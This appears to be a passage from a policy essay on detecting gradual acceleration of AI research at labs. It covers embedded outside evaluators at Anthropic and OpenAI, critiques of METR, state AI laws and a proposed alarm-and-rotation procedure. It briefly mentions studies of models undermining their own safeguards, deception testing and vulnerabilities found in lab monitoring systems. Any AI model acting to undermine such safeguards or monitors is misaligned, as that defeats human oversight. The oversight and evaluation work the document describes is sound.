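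Detection suffers particularly when a beginner replaces an experienced person. In the factory study, teams found more violations the longer their most senior member had worked for the auditing company, though each extra year added less. The published coefficients imply that a team whose longest-serving member had one year's service would find roughly 17% fewer violations than one with five years. Avoiding a returning auditor increased the number of violations found by only about 4%. A rotation scheme therefore needs enough experienced people to exchange, which is a serious obstacle in a field as small as evaluating AI labs.

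Training and reminders can sometimes produce a similar gain without replacing the inspector. Short and colleagues found that each extra training course taken by a team's best-trained member was associated with 0.14 more violations found per audit, so two courses matched about the same gain as avoiding a returning auditor. In *Inspection Technology, Detection and Compliance*, Jin and Lee (2013) found that Florida inspectors detected 11% more violations after the state gave them handheld devices that reminded them of 1,000 things they might check. That is close to the 13% to 18% gain from a new inspector. Reminders also keep the regular inspector's knowledge of the restaurant in use, but they can't help with problems that nobody has thought to list.

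The harm from bringing in a newcomer also depends on whether problems they miss while learning can be caught later. A restaurant inspector who misses a dirty fridge can find it at the next visit, but an anaesthetist who misses an allergy may not get another chance. In Cooper's reports, newcomers found 2.8 problems for every one that relief helped to cause. If those counts were representative, relief would do more harm than good when the average problem it helped to cause was more than 2.8 times as serious as the average problem it uncovered.

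Preparation can reduce the loss. For large and complex clients, Gipper and colleagues found signs that the next partner worked alongside the old one in the final year. New lead partners at those companies had no significant increase in hours in their first year, while those at smaller companies did. But a newcomer trained by the regular may also learn to ignore the same oddities.

Keeping a regular on the team has a similar drawback. Short and colleagues counted a team as familiar with a factory if at least one member had been there before. Their results were much the same for just the 10,648 audits by teams of two or more. Some of those teams may have consisted entirely of returning auditors, so the study doesn't show how a newcomer and a regular perform together. It does give a reason to have the newcomer inspect the site and write down findings before hearing the regular explain what is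 normal.

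## Combining fixed records, alarms and outside reviewers

In autumn 2026, leading AI labs began to give outside evaluators desks in their offices. These evaluators can see internal records, but most are there to study how models behave rather than how fast research is moving. Those who stay long will also get used to the pace. A fixed record, an alarm and a regular supply of newcomers could partly make up for these limitations.

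### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the main reason for working inside a lab. Outside testers used to receive a model shortly before its release, when the company might have been using it internally for a long time. A tester who arrives that late has missed most of the period in which the model could have sped up research.

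In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. In a passage quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), he compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess training as well as finished models.

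The first team came from METR. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six people received company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic has no veto. Anthropic can require redactions within categories set in advance, but it also decides what belongs in those categories. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that SecureBio and Accenture are also evaluators, and that evaluators should not hold equity in the company.

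METR opens its reports by stating the company's redaction rights and whether hidden information affected the conclusions. In November, METR had to tell readers that most of its best evidence on research speed was missing. It had much less to disclose in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models. Apart from exceptions marked in the text, METR knew of no further redacted information that mattered to its conclusions. The amount of important information that readers lose to redaction can therefore vary greatly by subject. Research speed is likely to be among the worst subjects, because the evidence is also commercially valuable.

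### OpenAI's pilots and the White House accord

On 12 September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised employee-like access. OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of partners but concluded that the terms fell short of Altman's promise. Transluce likewise states in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project with a larger team.

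| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
| Subject | Risk assessments | Whether models undermine their own or their successors' safeguards | How well OpenAI's tests capture deception and similar behaviour |
| Limits on publication | Anthropic can require redactions in preset categories | OpenAI can request redactions; information from staff needs its confirmation or independent evidence | OpenAI can request redactions; no results on internal-only models |

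METR's work at OpenAI covers both misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run and the systems that monitor its models. Goodfire studies what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. None of the four announced projects measures research speed. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI later released data on its models' *perplexity* over time. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so dated perplexity measurements could become part of a fixed record.

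Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Both limits would hamper a study of research speed, since METR's assessment of Anthropic drew on interviews and Slack polls. OpenAI replied that embedded assessment has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. It also said assessors can ask to speak to staff outside the approved list.

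Both companies have signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI companies agreed with President Trump on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up part of the message to companies as "police yourselves". This could change, as Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering binding rules, and The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that Trump plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

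### Gyges's objections to METR

Gyges argues that METR is not a meaningful check on Anthropic. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some lab staff. Gyges says an accountant with such ties would probably have to step aside. METR refuses cash from labs but accepts free use of their models, which is worth a lot of money. Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's funding to a RAND programme. Coefficient Giving, whose main backers have invested in Anthropic, gave money to that programme, but Gyges concedes there is no proof anyone meant it for METR.

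The other two objections are about METR's size and power. METR has told the press it has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Anthropic can also withdraw METR's access, whereas a bank supervisor works for a government.

The objection that outside reviewers are too small is the easiest to answer. METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, partly to track recursive self-improvement. Experienced evaluators remain scarce, but measuring research speed doesn't require watching every employee. METR's assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, and checking a well-kept series of scores each month should take fewer.

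METR showed some independence from Anthropic when it publicly disputed the company's August wording, seven weeks after Gyges wrote, but one disagreement can't show how often friendship or funding softens its judgement. METR has also been modest about its authority in the past, writing in a statement reproduced in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that nobody should consider it to have "audited" GPT-4 or Claude. Gyges's complaint about the comparison with bank supervisors therefore applies more to Amodei, who made the comparison, although Gyges also blames METR for not correcting it.

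The objection about power still stands, because METR's place at Anthropic depends on the company's consent until a government acts to support outside evaluators. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December how governments could do this, covering who pays the evaluators, what they can see and how they stay independent.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) calls for evidence about risk to be public. She thinks talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because companies rarely make structured claims about risk that anyone could verify. Research speed may be an exception. An evaluator could check the claim that "the average monthly gain on this index is less than 1.5 times its 2025 average", provided the company had fixed the index and the calculation beforehand.

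### When an evaluator becomes a regular

A permanent evaluator will eventually make comparisons the same way the staff do. Evaluators are usually rotated to prevent this, but rotating them every five years, as with bank examiners, could miss a change that takes only one year.

OpenAI's short pilots have the opposite weakness. If the invented lab's pace doubled evenly over a year, it would rise by only a third of its starting value during a four-month visit and an eighth during a six-week one. A visitor would have to learn about the rest of the increase from records.

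Short visits can still be useful. METR lists a three-week test of Anthropic's monitoring systems in March and another of OpenAI's in October. Both found new vulnerabilities, although the visitors were looking for faults rather than gradual changes. A lab could use both evaluators who stay long enough to know its records and short-term visitors who examine those records before they get used to the lab.

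### What the law lets regulators see

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI all leave research speed largely to the companies.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, comes closest to covering gradual changes in research speed. The largest developers must publish a safety framework that addresses risks from internal use of their models. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. A company that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. This would help outsiders notice if a company changed its threshold for research speed, but the law doesn't require frameworks to include one. A lab that doubled its research speed and judged the catastrophic risk to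 be low could leave the doubling out of its summary.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it is due to take effect in January 2027. It creates a state office to oversee large developers and gives them 72 hours to report safety incidents. This deadline would not apply to a gradual speed-up, because that is not an incident.

The European code asks companies that sign it to consider whether a model could automate AI research. Since August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office, which receives technical assistance from METR, has been able to demand information from model providers and fine them. But the duties it enforces generally apply to models that a company places on the European market, so a model that a lab uses only to build its successor can fall outside them.

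A regulator could begin to fill these gaps with figures that labs already have. Chan and colleagues recommend four measures for confidential reporting: how a lab uses AI in high-stakes decisions, incidents in which AI subverts the research process, how the lab divides its computing power, and the share of research spending that goes to capital. After a few years, these figures would give officials their own baseline.

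### A combined procedure

The following procedure is an inference from the evidence on memory, rotation and alarms. Nobody has tested it as a whole.

1. The lab freezes a set of tasks, along with the scoring rules, the hardware and a few old models to rerun. Staff and evaluators file dated forecasts of the next year's progress. Evaluators keep some of the tasks secret from the lab.
2. Each month, the lab compares its progress with a named reference year, using an alarm rule written in advance. If the lab later adopts a new baseline, it also keeps the old chart running.
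3. Every six months a new reviewer arrives, receives the dated records, and writes down an estimate of the change in pace before any briefing by staff or the other reviewer.
4. Reviewers serve for a year, so when one arrives, another has been there for six months and knows how the records were made.
5. A named body outside the research organisation receives every forecast, estimate and alarm directly. It has a deadline for responding, and the lab's managers cannot withhold an alarm from it.

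The first two steps keep the basis for comparison fixed. The third keeps the regulars' explanations from influencing the newcomer's estimate, and the fourth limits the loss of knowledge that is a drawback of rotation. The fifth deals with concealment, which better measurement cannot fix.

### The 12-month drift under this procedure

In the earlier example, the lab's pace rises evenly from 1 to 2 points a month over 12 months, with a typical random error of 1 point in each month's gain. The cumulative-sum chart uses the same settings as before. New reviewers arrive at the ends of months 6, 12 and 18 and compare the average monthly gain over the last six months with the average for the reference year. The difference has a standard error of 0.5 points.

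The frozen tasks also measure labour uplift, which starts at 1. The table assumes that AI causes the whole speed-up and that the toy model (pace = 0.5 + 0.5 × √uplift) is correct. It leaves out random errors.

| End of month | Pace | What the records show | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.25 | Labour uplift has reached 2.25 | Whoever times work on the frozen tasks |
| 6 | 1.50 | The six-month average is 1.29, well within random error | Nobody, from the scores alone |
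| 12 | 2.00 | The six-month average is 1.79, or 1.6 standard errors above the old pace | The second newcomer, tentatively |
| 12 | 2.00 | The index has gained 18.5 points in a year, against a forecast of 12 | Anyone who opens the filed forecasts |
| 17 | 2.00 | The cumulative sum passes its limit | The named body |
| 18 | 2.00 | The six-month average is 2.00, or two standard errors above the old pace | The third newcomer, with more confidence |

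Staff who compare each month with the previous six would again miss the drift. It is easier to detect against the year-old forecast. If the old pace was known exactly, a 90% forecast range for the year would run from about 6 to 18 points, so the expected gain of 18.5 points lies just outside it. Revising the forecast every quarter would have hidden most of the difference.

Labour uplift gives by far the earliest warning, but it is the signal most affected by the problems of surveys and trials. If new chips caused the speed-up instead, uplift would stay at 1 and only the later signals would appear.

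The body therefore needs a rule for combining signals. If any one signal is enough to open an investigation, the investigation could begin in month 3. Requiring two independent signals would delay it until about month 12, and waiting for the chart would delay it until month 17. The body should choose the rule before the first signal arrives, because afterwards anyone who dislikes the result can ask for one more confirmation.

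### False alarms, secrecy and slow reviews

Acting whenever any one signal appears makes false alarms more common. The chart alone would raise one about every 28 years. Suppose newcomers report a speed-up whenever the six-month average is at least 0.8 points above the old pace. At a lab whose pace never changed, that would happen about once every nine years. If the two signals' errors were independent, together they would cause a false alarm about every seven years. That rate is tolerable if an alarm only opens a review, but less so if it stops a training run, so a lab might reserve disruptive measures for cases that the review confirms.

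Burdensome measures would also give staff a reason to avoid setting off the alarm. They could delay testing a strong model, call a frozen task obsolete, or move work into areas that the index doesn't cover. Keeping tasks secret and letting evaluators choose the test dates make this harder. Frozen tasks will eventually become too easy. Before that happens, the lab can run old and new tasks on the same models for several months to link the two scales.

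The records would be valuable to competitors and thieves. In a security update, METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key for using public models in March. In May, attackers tried and failed to reach internal data through a part of METR's system exposed by mistake. METR believes no sensitive information was accessed, but called both incidents near-misses. Keeping the records on the lab's premises reduces this risk. The public could receive only the alarm rule and whether the alarm had gone off, which would reveal little about how the lab works.

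Transluce's agreement offers a partial model for who should receive the unpublished findings. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get Transluce's complete findings, including anything left out of the public version. But that committee is part of OpenAI's own governance. A company would find it harder to overrule a government office that received the same alarm, though staff might speak less freely if they knew a regulator would read their words.

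Review can also be slower than the change. On 5 November, METR published its view of the models Anthropic had on 15 July, 113 days earlier. If a review of the invented lab took as long after the alarm in month 17, readers would learn the result in month 21, when the index was 15.5 points above where the old pace would have put it. Chan and colleagues define the *oversight gap* as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. They note that automated researchers can produce more experiments, code and decisions that need review in the same time, so a fixed team of reviewers would tend to fall further behind as research sped up. The named body should therefore publish a short preliminary finding within a few weeks and leave disputes about the cause for later.

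### A two-week comparison period

In November 2026, Anthropic announced an experiment in which it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Researchers will presumably keep using older models during the wait, so the company could compare their output in those two weeks with what they produce afterwards. The comparison would measure what one new model adds, rather than what AI as a whole adds.

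Multiplying the results for successive models would give the total change since the first wait, which would serve as a fixed baseline. Five gains of 15%, as in the earlier example, would roughly double researchers' speed.

A single comparison between two fortnights would show little. If researchers' output varies by about 10% from one fortnight to the next for unrelated reasons, the difference between the two has a standard error of about 14%, so a 15% improvement could easily be luck. If five new models each brought a 15% improvement, output would roughly double, and the five comparisons combined would put that doubling a little over two standard errors from no change. At one new model every two months, that would take about ten months.

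Researchers could also distort the comparison. Anyone who knows a better model is two weeks away may postpone the tasks it would help with most, much as developers in METR's second trial held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. This would make the new model look more useful than it is. But people also need time to learn a new model, which would make it look less useful in the first two weeks. A finished training run may also free chips for experiments at about the same time.

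Anthropic could avoid most of these problems by giving a random half of its research teams the model after 14 days and the other half after 28. In the third and fourth weeks, both halves would work under the same conditions apart from the model, although the second half might still postpone some work while waiting for it.
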